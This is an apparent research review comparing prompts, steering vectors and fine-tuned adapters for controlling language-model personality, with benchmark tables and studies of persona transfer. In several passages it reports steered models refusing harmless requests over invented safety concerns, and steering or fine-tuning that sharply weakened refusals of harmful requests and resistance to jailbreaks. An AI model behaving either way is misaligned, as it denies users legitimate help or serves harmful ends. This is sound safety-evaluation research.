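Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, built a benchmark called SteerEval that sets goals at three levels of detail. One of its personality goals is autonomy:

- **Level 1** names the trait. The model should sound autonomous, not dependent.
- **Level 2** adds a manner of showing it. The model should describe its decisions as its own choices.
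- **Level 3** asks for exact wording. The answer should contain "self-authored".

The benchmark does the same for sentiment and for features of language such as redundancy, with 72 goals in all and 30 test questions for each. GPT-4.1-mini scored every answer from 0 to 4 on how well it met the goal, how well it followed the user's instruction and how fluent it was. The researchers combined the three scores with a harmonic mean, so one low score lowers the result more than it would lower an ordinary average. Scores of 4, 4 and 1 give 3 / (1/4 + 1/4 + 1/1) = 2, while their ordinary average is 3.

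The study compared two kinds of prompt, a bare instruction and an instruction with three examples, with several kinds of steering. These included the usual difference of means and RePS, which trains the vector on pairs of good and bad answers. On Gemma 2 9B, the prompts averaged 3.10 and 3.12 over all the goals, while difference of means averaged 1.98 and RePS 2.56. A third steering method averaged only 1.11.

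That looks like an easy win for prompting, but the scores for the personality goals show where most of the gap comes from:

| Method | Gemma, level 1 | Gemma, level 2 | Gemma, level 3 | Llama, level 1 | Llama, level 2 | Llama, level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0.58 | 1.01 | 0.06 | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.06 |
| Instruction | 2.99 | 3.21 | 3.17 | 2.46 | 3.14 | 3.36 |
| Instruction and examples | 3.10 | 3.27 | 3.47 | 3.25 | 3.55 | 3.44 |
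| Difference of means | 3.10 | 3.10 | 0.05 | 2.58 | 2.99 | 0.08 |
| Trained vector | 3.04 | 3.48 | 2.12 | 2.97 | 3.29 | 0.86 |

In Gemma, simple steering matched the better prompt on broad traits, but its score fell sharply on exact wording. Without the level 3 goals, Gemma's averages over all three areas are 3.09 and 3.12 for the prompts, 2.93 for difference of means and 2.87 for the trained vector. The drop on exact wording hardly matters for controlling personality, because a developer who wants a chatbot to use the word "self-authored" can ask for it.

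The Llama 3.1 8B results matter more for step 3. The trained vector beat the bare instruction on both of the broader levels, but adding three examples to the prompt put prompting ahead again. A researcher could therefore make either method look better by choosing the prompt. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the prompt with examples also beat both vectors on these levels.

Steering and prompting also had different weaknesses. On Gemma's level 1 personality goals, steering with difference of means expressed the trait more strongly than the prompt with examples (3.16 against 2.71) but followed the user's instructions less well (3.28 against 3.87). The researchers searched for the best steering strength for each goal but did not search for the best prompt, which should have helped steering. But they steered each model at only one layer, and another might have worked better.

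### Traits and identities

A vector may be good for some kinds of character and bad for others. Bas and Novak tested 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B, using their one-line persona prompt as the comparison. These are the average trait scores from 0 to 100 for four of their five groups:

| Group | Steering | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
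| Persona archetypes, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

The fifth group, formatting and style cues, gave mixed results. Steering worked for double spacing, but for capital letters it often did worse than the prompt.

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can shift a disposition but can't supply knowledge. A prompt that names Marie Curie lets the model draw on whatever it learned about her, while a vector built from a few prompts may capture a scientific tone but not facts such as her work on radium. This is plausible, though Bas and Novak steered only at layer 15 and acknowledge that other layers might suit identities better.

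Steering also made responses much less relevant and coherent. The average relevance score was 44.0, compared with 78.6 for the weaker of two prompting baselines, and coherence was 49.3, compared with about 88. These averages cover all the groups, so they don't show how much relevance fell when the model was steered towards a personality trait alone.

The lead of 2.9 points on personality is too small to be reliable. In the same paper's experiment on steering strength, Bas and Novak report that personality traits reached lower peak scores than persona archetypes, the reverse of the order in the table. They also warn that their LLM judge may score a caricature higher than a subtle portrayal. A model that mentions its love of parties in every answer might get a high extraversion score and still be a poor imitation of an outgoing person.

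### Teaching steering to imitate a prompt

If prompts work better than steering, steering might improve by copying their effect on the model's activations. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) first measured that effect. They took replies that a model had written under a persona prompt, ran them through the model with and without the prompt, and subtracted the activations without the prompt from those with it. The difference is what the prompt adds at each token. For sycophancy, the prompt changed the activations a great deal at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same amount at every token.

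Their method lets the amount vary:

h ← h + α · λ(h) · v, where λ(h) = max(0, w·h + b)

The new part is λ(h), which uses learned parameters w and b to turn a token's current activation into a reading. If the reading is −0.3, λ is 0 and the activation doesn't change. If the reading is 0.8, λ is 0.8 and the method adds 0.8αv to the activation. The researchers trained v, w and b to make the steered activations match the prompted ones, using only coherent replies in which the prompt had produced the trait.

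They tested the method on three traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Stronger steering can always raise the trait score but makes the prose worse, so they adjusted the strength until the steered replies were as coherent as the prompted ones. The table gives the average trait scores, from 0 to 100, at that strength.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
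| Trained to imitate, one layer, constant amount | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Trained to imitate, one layer, varying amount | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained to imitate, all layers, constant amount | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Trained to imitate, all layers, varying amount | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

The first row shows the simple method behind many personality vectors. Prompting scored two to three times as high as this method, but training closed the gap. Letting the amount of steering vary between tokens helped considerably when the researchers steered at one layer, but made little difference when they steered at every layer. So the idea that a prompt acts mainly on certain tokens explains only part of the improvement.

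These results support step 4, since the best steering matched prompting in the two Llama models and beat it in Qwen. They give much weaker support to step 3, because the method learns from the model's own successful replies to persona prompts and so needs prompts that already work at least some of the time. Steering might still have an advantage late in a conversation, when the original prompt is thousands of tokens back but the vector still acts on every new token. Heyman and Vandeputte didn't test this, since they scored only single answers.

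The researchers also found that developers can combine prompting and steering. On a test of formatting instructions, Gemma 2 2B complied 66.8% of the time with a prompt alone and 83.2% of the time when they added steering at one layer, though coherence fell from 88.6 to 84.5. Compliance in the other three models rose by between 7 and 24 percentage points. The test measured formatting, not personality, but the same combination seems worth trying when a persona keeps fading.

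### From short questions to emails and summaries

A steering vector that works on one kind of task may not work on another. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tested this with 36 writing styles, including formal tone, sarcasm and rhyme. They built each vector from a model's answers to short questions, such as what makes a good cup of coffee, and tuned its layer and strength on similar questions. They then applied the vectors while the model wrote emails and summaries.

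Even on the short questions, some vectors worked much better than others. Those for formal tone, bullet points and rhetorical questions worked well in both Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, while those for rhyme and screenplay style were among the worst. The researchers suggest that steering suits styles that affect the whole text and that the model already tends to use. Rhyme matters mainly at the ends of lines, so adding the same vector at every token is poorly suited to producing it.

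Many scores changed substantially on the new tasks. More styles weakened in summaries than in emails, perhaps because summaries are normally impersonal. Some styles became stronger, including tweet style, which became much stronger in both models.

This is close to the test that step 4 needs, and simple steering did poorly on it. But the result is hard to interpret. The researchers used one LLM judge for the short questions and another, with a different scale, for the emails and summaries, so some of the difference in scores may come from the change of judge. They also had no prompting baseline. The effect of a sarcasm prompt might fade just as much in summaries, since the effect of trait prompts also depended on the role in the dialogues that Nagao and colleagues studied.

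Combining styles was even harder. With two vectors at once, the average trait score was 16 to 40 points lower than with one, depending on the model and the combination method. The drop was at least 20 points for the methods that kept the text reasonably coherent. With four vectors, most methods produced little or none of the requested styles. Feng and colleagues had combined two personality vectors with almost no loss, so the problem may depend on which traits are combined.

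### Changing the weights

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights (its trained parameters) by training it further on text that shows the desired trait, whereas prompts and vectors leave the weights unchanged. The main attraction of fine-tuning is that the trait no longer depends on a prompt, whose influence can fade, or on software that intervenes as the model generates text.

Retraining every weight is expensive, so researchers often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small addition called an adapter:

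W′ = W + sBA

W is one of the model's weight matrices. It has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers, which LoRA does not change. LoRA trains only B, which has 4,096 rows and 64 columns, and A, which has 64 rows and 4,096 columns. Together, B and A have 524,288 numbers, about 3% as many as W. The number s sets how strongly the adapter acts.

Because an adapter is added to the model's weights, a developer can weaken it by lowering s, or combine two traits by adding both adapters. These operations resemble scaling and adding steering vectors, and they carry similar risks. Halving s may not halve the trait, and two adapters that work well separately may interfere with each other.

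#### A three-way comparison

Handa, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation*, compared all three methods on Gemma 2 2B. Their fairly strong prompt showed examples of all the Big Five traits before asking for one. They trained a separate adapter for each trait. The table shows how much each method raised the trait score, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows the average change in accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge; −0.07 means a loss of seven percentage points.

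| Method | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism | Openness | Conscientiousness | Change in MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.24 | 0.81 | −0.07 |
| Steering | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.29 | −0.26 |
| Adapter | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.78 | −0.07 |

Openness was hard to raise with all three methods, which the researchers attribute to models being open by default. Steering raised every trait less than the other two methods did and reduced performance the most. Steering towards agreeableness lowered accuracy by 45 percentage points on a test where guessing earns about 25%. These results don't seem to support the abstract's description of steering's effectiveness as "competitive".

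Handa and colleagues conclude that training produces the strongest traits but harms the model's abilities more than prompting does. Their MMLU results don't support the claim about harm, because average scores fell equally with both methods, though the adapters did somewhat worse on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for AI assistants. In Llama 3 8B, the researchers tested only prompts and adapters. Neither did much harm on either benchmark, and the adapters raised the traits more on average (0.75 against 0.65).

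Agreeableness accounts for that lead. In Llama, the adapter raised it by 0.95 and the prompt raised it by only 0.32. The two were close on most other traits. However, the classifier that scored the traits came from the same earlier project as the adapters' training data. If the training texts have quirks that the classifier learned to associate with agreeableness, an adapter could score well by copying them.

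#### Success on a questionnaire

Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) measured traits in three ways in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, which makes their comparison more informative. They gave the models a personality questionnaire, asked them how they would respond in particular situations, and ran the models' writing through a classifier trained on essays by people with known personality scores.

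For extraversion in Llama 3.1 8B, training did very well on the questionnaire but worse on the situations and the writing, another example of the gap between self-report and behaviour.

For extraversion, steering at a few middle layers matched or beat the best prompt on both the situations and the writing. The prompt with examples pushed nearly every answer about a situation to the maximum score of 5, so the model was equally outgoing whatever was happening. For the other traits, prompting generally worked better than steering.

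The researchers also tried to set emotions such as joy and anger, and reported the costs in more detail:

| Method | Answers with the intended emotion | Fluency (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with examples | 87.3% | 4.6 |
| Vector at two middle layers | 74.6% | 4.3 |
| Vector at all layers | 92.4% | 2.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 73.5% | 4.8 |

Steering at every layer produced the most emotion but ruined the prose. Heyman and Vandeputte also steered at every layer and got good results, probably because they trained the interventions to work together instead of adding separately built vectors.

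Steering did have one clear advantage. Raising the steering coefficient smoothly increased how much emotion the model showed, while words such as "slightly" and "intensely" in a prompt only partly controlled it. Fine-tuning also allowed fairly smooth control through the number of training steps. A game developer who wants a character to grow gradually angrier over a scene has a good reason to use a steering vector, as long as the coefficient stays low enough to keep the dialogue readable.

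Every method had counterintuitive side effects on safety. Steering towards agreeableness made the model more likely to agree with stereotypes, and fine-tuning towards neuroticism weakened its resistance to attacks meant to elicit harmful answers. Steering towards joy and prompting for it both made the model refuse fewer harmful requests. Developers therefore have to repeat safety tests after changing a model's personality by any method.

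### Does a trained character carry over?

A trait trained into a model's weights may still appear only in some contexts, depending on what the model learned. A model trained on a thousand cheerful answers to customers may learn to be cheerful in general, or only with customers.

Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to keep a consistent persona. In reinforcement learning, a model produces text, receives a score for it, and is adjusted to make high-scoring text more likely. The score depended on whether the model's lines fitted its persona prompt and its own earlier statements. The models played a patient, a student and a chat partner, and the training reduced inconsistency by more than 55%. Some of that gain may come from learning what scores well. Still, the training targets persona drift itself,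 and it does so by making the model better at following its persona prompt through a conversation. This is some evidence against the view that prompts are inherently too fragile.

Experience with a large commercial model is less encouraging. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's alignment training frequently fails to carry over to new situations, and that work on Claude's character has often changed its behaviour only in a narrow range of contexts. This is an insider's observation without published numbers, but Anthropic has more practice at training character than most of the research teams discussed here. It suggests that a model's personality can still depend on context after training that was supposed to fix this.

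Training sometimes generalizes better than this. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer test conversations and on larger models. These failures already had public benchmarks, which gave the agents a clear target. A character such as "warm but not gushing" has none, so it may be harder to train.

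Lindsey also gives a reason to look inside models even if developers don't steer them. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so their text may reveal less about what is going wrong. Reading activations could then help developers notice a change in personality, even when the best correction is a prompt or more training.

### Strong in one answer or steady across many

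Most of these comparisons measure how strongly a trait shows in a single answer, but steps 3 and 4 are about whether it stays the same when the context changes. A method can win on the first and lose on the second. In this invented example, a benchmark of single answers would rank the prompt first:

| Method | First answer | After 100 rounds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 90 | 50 | −40 |
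| Steering | 75 | 70 | −5 |

Someone who needs a character to last would prefer the second row. Real results may not look like this, because a steered trait could fade just as much, and the single-answer scores don't measure whether it does.

Xu and colleagues, Bas and Novak, Heyman and Vandeputte, and Handa and colleagues all scored replies to separate questions. The "stability" scores in Handa and colleagues describe how much benchmark results vary, not how well a personality lasts. Banayeeanzade and colleagues changed how they measured the trait but didn't follow it through a conversation. The experiment on emails and summaries changed the task but had no prompts for comparison. The reinforcement learning experiment covered whole conversations, but it tested training rather than steering.

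The comparisons are evidence against a simple ranking in which steering beats prompting, and they leave mostly open how steady each method keeps a trait. A direct test would give one open model the same trait in four ways: a detailed prompt, the same prompt with reminders that stay in the conversation, a steering vector, and an adapter. It would then measure how strongly the model shows the trait in several kinds of task, early and late in the conversation, and how relevant its answers are. Reminders are worth including because they are easy to add and have already worked in long coding sessions.

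These teams also steered mostly small models, with between 2 and 9 billion parameters. The one exception was a Llama model with 70 billion. Larger models tend to hold a prompted persona better, so the case for steering may be weaker for the models most people use.

### Access and cost

Anyone who can type to a model can prompt it. A prompt with examples takes perhaps an hour to write, and the developer can change it at any time. But the prompt adds computation whenever it is used, because the model has to process it along with the rest of the conversation, and a prompt with examples of five personalities can be long.

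Steering requires access to the activations, so only people who run an open model themselves and companies that own closed models can use it. Subbiah and colleagues worked only with open models for this reason. The vector is small, and adding it takes little computation. Most of the work comes earlier, when someone has to generate contrasting answers for each trait and model, filter them, and search for a suitable layer and strength. Bas and Novak used 200 examples per behaviour, and Heyman and Vandeputte generated 2,000 replies per trait before filtering.

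Bas and Novak found practically no correlation between the distance separating a steering vector's positive and negative examples and the resulting trait score (r = −0.045). Collecting more examples was more useful, at least for their vegan persona, because it let them steer harder before the quality of the answers collapsed.

Training requires access to the weights, or a provider that offers fine-tuning as a service. It also requires suitable examples and a powerful processor, though not necessarily for long. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, AI agents trained their target model for about 30 minutes per attempt on a single high-end chip. Once trained, the adapter adds little computation to each reply. But correcting a mistake means training again, whereas a developer can fix a prompt in a minute and change a steering coefficient between replies.

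## Steering vectors under a changed persona

Researchers usually build a steering vector while the model is acting as its default Assistant. A developer may then want to use it while the model is playing a pirate or a tutor, or after the Assistant has drifted during a long conversation. Step 4, the claim that directions inside the model control a trait more consistently than prompts do, depends on this working. If the direction for "outgoing" changes with the persona, steering depends on context too, and replacing a prompt with a vector doesn't solve the problem.

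### The same vector on different questions

Even before anyone changed the persona, Tan, Chanin and colleagues found in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) that a steering vector's effect could vary a lot from input to input. For some concepts, irrelevant features of the input explained much of this variation. The vectors often kept working when the researchers changed the prompt, but for several concepts a reasonable change made them unreliable.

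Average scores hide differences in a vector's effect from one question to the next. Suppose a vector raises extraversion by 20 points on average over ten questions. It might add 20 points every time, or it might add 50 on six questions and subtract 25 on the other four, which would make it of little use in a chatbot.

Before they steer, researchers can also check how much the examples disagree, which *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* identifies as a warning sign along with overlap between the two groups of activations. Each pair of contrasting examples has its own difference in activations, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. In the toy model with two numbers per activation, the three differences are (3, 2), (3, 6) and (3, 4). They all point roughly the same way as their average, (3, 4), with a mean cosine similarity to it of 0.98.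 The differences (9, −2), (−3, 10) and (3, 4) would give the same steering vector, but their mean similarity to it is only 0.67, so steering is less likely to work reliably.

### The same trait under another persona

*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (ICML 2026) tests the premise of step 4 most directly. The researchers extracted trait vectors again while the model played assigned personas. They found that the model represented the same trait, such as assertiveness, differently depending on the persona, and the differences were consistent across traits and personas.

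The differences also corresponded to differences in how the model behaved under steering and in how well probes worked. A probe detects something, such as a trait, from the model's activations. The researchers warn that both vectors and probes may work less well as a model moves away from the Assistant, which would make them less useful against persona drift.

In the toy model, the Assistant's vector for "outgoing" is (3, 4). Suppose that when the model plays a pirate, its average outgoing and reserved replies differ by (5, 0) instead, so the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6. Adding half of the Assistant's vector, (1.5, 2), moves the pirate only 1.5 along its own outgoing direction, compared with 2.5 for the Assistant. The perpendicular component of 2 changes something else, perhaps how polite the pirate is. A probe that uses the Assistant's vector and threshold may also misclassify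 some of the pirate's replies, because the outgoing and reserved averages are only 3 apart along that vector instead of 5.

We can't tell from the angle alone how much of the steering effect is lost in a real model, though. Yoo and colleagues found that Assistant axes built in different languages could point in quite different directions and still steer Qwen almost equally well.

### One direction in six personas

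A direction can also transfer surprisingly well between personas. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma 3 27B pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, such as a maths problem and a story, and let it choose which to do. They used these choices to score how much the model favoured each task, then trained a probe to predict the scores from the activations. They call the probe's direction the preference vector, and they built it using only data from the default Assistant.

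Then they gave the model six other personas: a mathematician, a power-hungry strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, an AI that believes it has experiences, and a cruel man called Damien Kross. To steer the model's choice between two tasks, they added the vector to the activations for one task's text and subtracted it from the activations for the other's. Moving from the strongest steering against a task to the strongest steering towards it raised the chance that the model chose it from about 5% to about 95% on average. Even for the least responsive persona, the chance rose by 81 percentage points. Steering on only one task's text had roughly half the effect.

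The vector could even make Kross choose a helpful task over a harmful one, so it doesn't simply make the model follow its persona prompt more closely.

This is good evidence for step 4, though the choices are over tasks rather than personality traits. The effect also survived a small change in the conversation. When the researchers moved Kross's persona prompt to an earlier message, the range of choices under steering narrowed only from 6–94% to 10–90%. This is a much weaker test than steering after a hundred rounds would be.

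#### Reading and steering can come apart

The probe's readings transferred less well, and its predictions for Kross correlated with his actual preferences at only 0.24. But his preferences correlated with the Assistant's at −0.15, so a probe that had learned only the Assistant's preferences should have done worse than guessing, which suggests that some of what it learned also applied to Kross.

The researchers also trained a separate probe on each persona. These probes had an average cosine similarity of only 0.09, yet each predicted the other personas' preferences better than the similarity of their tastes would suggest. This can happen if, for example, two numbers in an activation always rise and fall together. One probe could use only the first number and another only the second, so the probes would be at right angles but always agree. A low similarity between two probes therefore doesn't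 prove that the model represents something differently under each persona. The ICML study has better evidence for such a difference because the differences between its vectors corresponded to differences in behaviour.

Two results on the much larger Qwen 3.5 122B are less encouraging. The probe predicted the model's preferences very well, with a correlation of about 0.94, but in a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, steering at ordinary strengths moved the model's choices by at most 6 percentage points. When the researchers trained a sadistic character into Qwen's weights, the Assistant's probe predicted almost nothing about the character's preferences. The probe did transfer to characters trained into the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, so good transfer in one model doesn't guarantee it in another.

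### How one direction can have different effects

On open-ended questions, the preference vector's effect depended on the persona. Steering raised Kross's evilness rating from 3.1 to 4.9, while the Assistant's stayed at about 1.0 at every strength the researchers tried. In their examples, the contrarian persona also became more contrarian.

The Assistant changed in other ways. Strong steering in one direction made it refuse harmless requests over invented safety concerns, and strong steering in the other made it turn down work as beneath it.

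These results make sense if the vector represents something like "good by the current persona's standards". The probe's readings support this, since harmful tasks scored an average of 4.5 points below harmless ones for the Assistant but 1.2 points above them for Kross. When the model chooses between two tasks, the researchers can attach this approval to either one, and almost any persona will pick the approved task. An open-ended question has no such options, so the persona determines what receives the extra approval.

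Weaker refusals may explain part of Kross's change. Without steering, Gemma sometimes refused to play him, even when asked only what makes a meaningful life, but with steering it answered in his voice. The same vector raised the Assistant's compliance with a set of harmful requests from 0% to 65%, so it affects refusals too.

Personality vectors could behave in the same way. A developer might test an "enthusiastic" vector on the Assistant and get cheerful offers of help, then find that the same vector makes a villain persona enthusiastic about poisoning people. The vector would have transferred, since it made both characters more enthusiastic, but the safety test on the Assistant would not have revealed the problem.

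#### What personas share inside the model

*Many Are My Names* suggests a reason why steering vectors often transfer only partially between personas. The paper uses sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many features, to compare Gemma 3 4B's Assistant with a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog. Of the features selected for study, 24 were present in all five speakers at layer 9, but only 9 were at layer 22. The deeper layers had more features for particular styles and subjects. A vector might therefore transfer better from a layer where the personas share more features, although the paper didn't test this.

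Even features associated with one persona often worked on others. At layer 22, 94% of the features that affect tone and 71% of those that introduce a subject also had a consistent effect on the Assistant. The percentages are probably lower for features in general, because the researchers had already discarded most features that lacked consistent steering effects.

### A reading that reverses during a conversation

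Sometimes the conversation changes the role without anyone assigning a persona. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, looked for a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separates true answers from false ones. They then measured the margin, which for a single question is

margin = reading for the true answer − reading for the false answer

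If the probe's readings are 3 for the true answer and −2 for the false one, the margin is 5. If they later become −1 and 2, the margin is −3, and the probe rates the false answer as more factual.

This kind of reversal happened in two conversations, one about the model's consciousness and one in which the model ended up describing itself as a god. The margins became negative for questions related to the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences), but stayed roughly the same for basic science questions. Most of the tests replayed scripts that Gemma hadn't written, but a conversation it took part in gave similar results. A story clearly presented as science fiction had a much weaker effect. This fits the idea that the readings change because the model is playing a role.

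An earlier version of the direction reversed when a user declared that it was "opposite day", so the researchers trained the new one not to reverse in that case. It still reversed in the longer conversations.

They also found that steering along a direction can have very different effects at different points in a conversation. A vector applied to every new token may therefore no longer have the same effect late in a conversation. Lu and colleagues' rule for keeping a model near its Assistant persona also depends on a measurement that must mean the same thing throughout the conversation. However, the steering finding concerned factuality, which isn't a personality trait, and the conversations were unusual. An extraversion vector may well keep its effect through a long conversation about customer complaints.

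### Traits that have room to move

A vector may also have little effect because the model already shows the trait. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, checked 53 traits in Qwen3 8B and gpt-oss-20b. An LLM judge scored each trait from 0 to 100 with and without steering, and the researchers sorted the traits into three groups:

- Natural traits scored at least 70 without steering, and steering added no more than 10 points.
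- Steerable traits scored below 70, and steering added at least 10 points.
- Intractable traits scored below 70 and hardly responded, or the model wouldn't write the examples needed to build a vector.

| Kind of trait | Qwen: natural | Qwen: steerable | Qwen: intractable | gpt-oss: natural | gpt-oss: steerable | gpt-oss: intractable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapist's manner (17) | 6 | 10 | 1 | 6 | 10 | 1 |
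| General, including the Big Five (19) | 3 | 16 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Primary school teaching (8) | 6 | 2 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Working as an agent (9) | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The models differed most on the general traits. Some personality directions that worked well in Qwen had little effect in gpt-oss, so a trait that is easy to steer in one model may not be easy to steer in another. The most useful layer was usually layer 20 in Qwen and layer 15 in gpt-oss.

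The labels are tentative. The researchers only tried to strengthen traits, so a "natural" trait might still be easy to weaken. They also averaged the gain over several layers, so a trait could look intractable even if steering worked well at one of them. Finally, gpt-oss judged both models' answers, including its own.

Whether a trait is labeled intractable can depend heavily on the method used to build its vector. Gpt-oss refused to write examples of the "evil" trait, so the researchers built the vector from a version that someone else had fine-tuned to be less principled. When they added this vector to the original model, its average evil score reached 62 at the best setting, though individual scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 44. The original model could therefore express the trait, even though the usual procedure had found no vector for it.

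Steering two traits at once could weaken both. In Qwen, this happened in 40 of the 171 pairs of general traits, and in all 40, both traits were steerable. The researchers applied both vectors at maximum strength, so lower strengths might cause fewer failures.

These results describe the models without an assigned persona. Patience is natural in both Assistants, but a grumpy character might score 30 for it, which would leave plenty of room for a vector to raise the score. The audit would have to be repeated for that character, and a full search over layers and strengths takes around ten hours per trait on a powerful processor. As a quicker first step, Zeng and colleagues used the unsteered score on 20 to 40 questions and a check for refusals, which together predicted the full label for about 90% of traits.

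### What a developer would have to measure again

Suppose a developer has a "patient" vector that works on the Assistant and wants to use it on a gruff innkeeper in a game. The developer should first measure how patient the innkeeper is without the vector. The developer also needs patient and impatient replies in the innkeeper's voice to check whether the probe still separates them. If it doesn't, it would be better to build a new vector from those replies than to apply the old one more strongly.

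The layer and steering coefficient also need retesting at the settings the game will use, because calibration at one temperature may not hold at another. In *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (2026), researchers built vectors for six occupational roles. At a temperature of 1.0, steering raised Qwen's success rate at expressing the role from 9.3% to 32.0%. At 1.5, the answers stayed coherent only at a third of that steering strength, and the gain was indistinguishable from zero.

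These tests should include a random vector of the same length, because adding any large enough vector may change a model's behaviour. In the experiment with occupational roles, random vectors had no clear effect, which makes it more likely that the real vectors worked because of their direction. The developer should look at individual replies as well as the average, and repeat some of the questions late in a long conversation. If the innkeeper has to make decisions, such as whether to let a rude guest stay, the developer should check those separately from his tone.

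Safety tests have to cover the method the game will use to set a character's personality. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Persona Non Grata* that prompted and steered personas fail in different ways, and that the pattern depends on the model. An innkeeper who refuses harmful requests when a prompt sets his personality might comply when a steering vector sets it, or the other way round. A developer who uses both methods together has to test the combination too.

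Building the vector from several personas might reduce this work. When Gilg and colleagues trained their preference probe on four personas instead of one, without increasing the number of tasks, its average correlation with the preferences of new personas rose from 0.49 to 0.71. The experiment tested only how well the probe predicts preferences, so it is still unknown whether a vector built this way steers more reliably.
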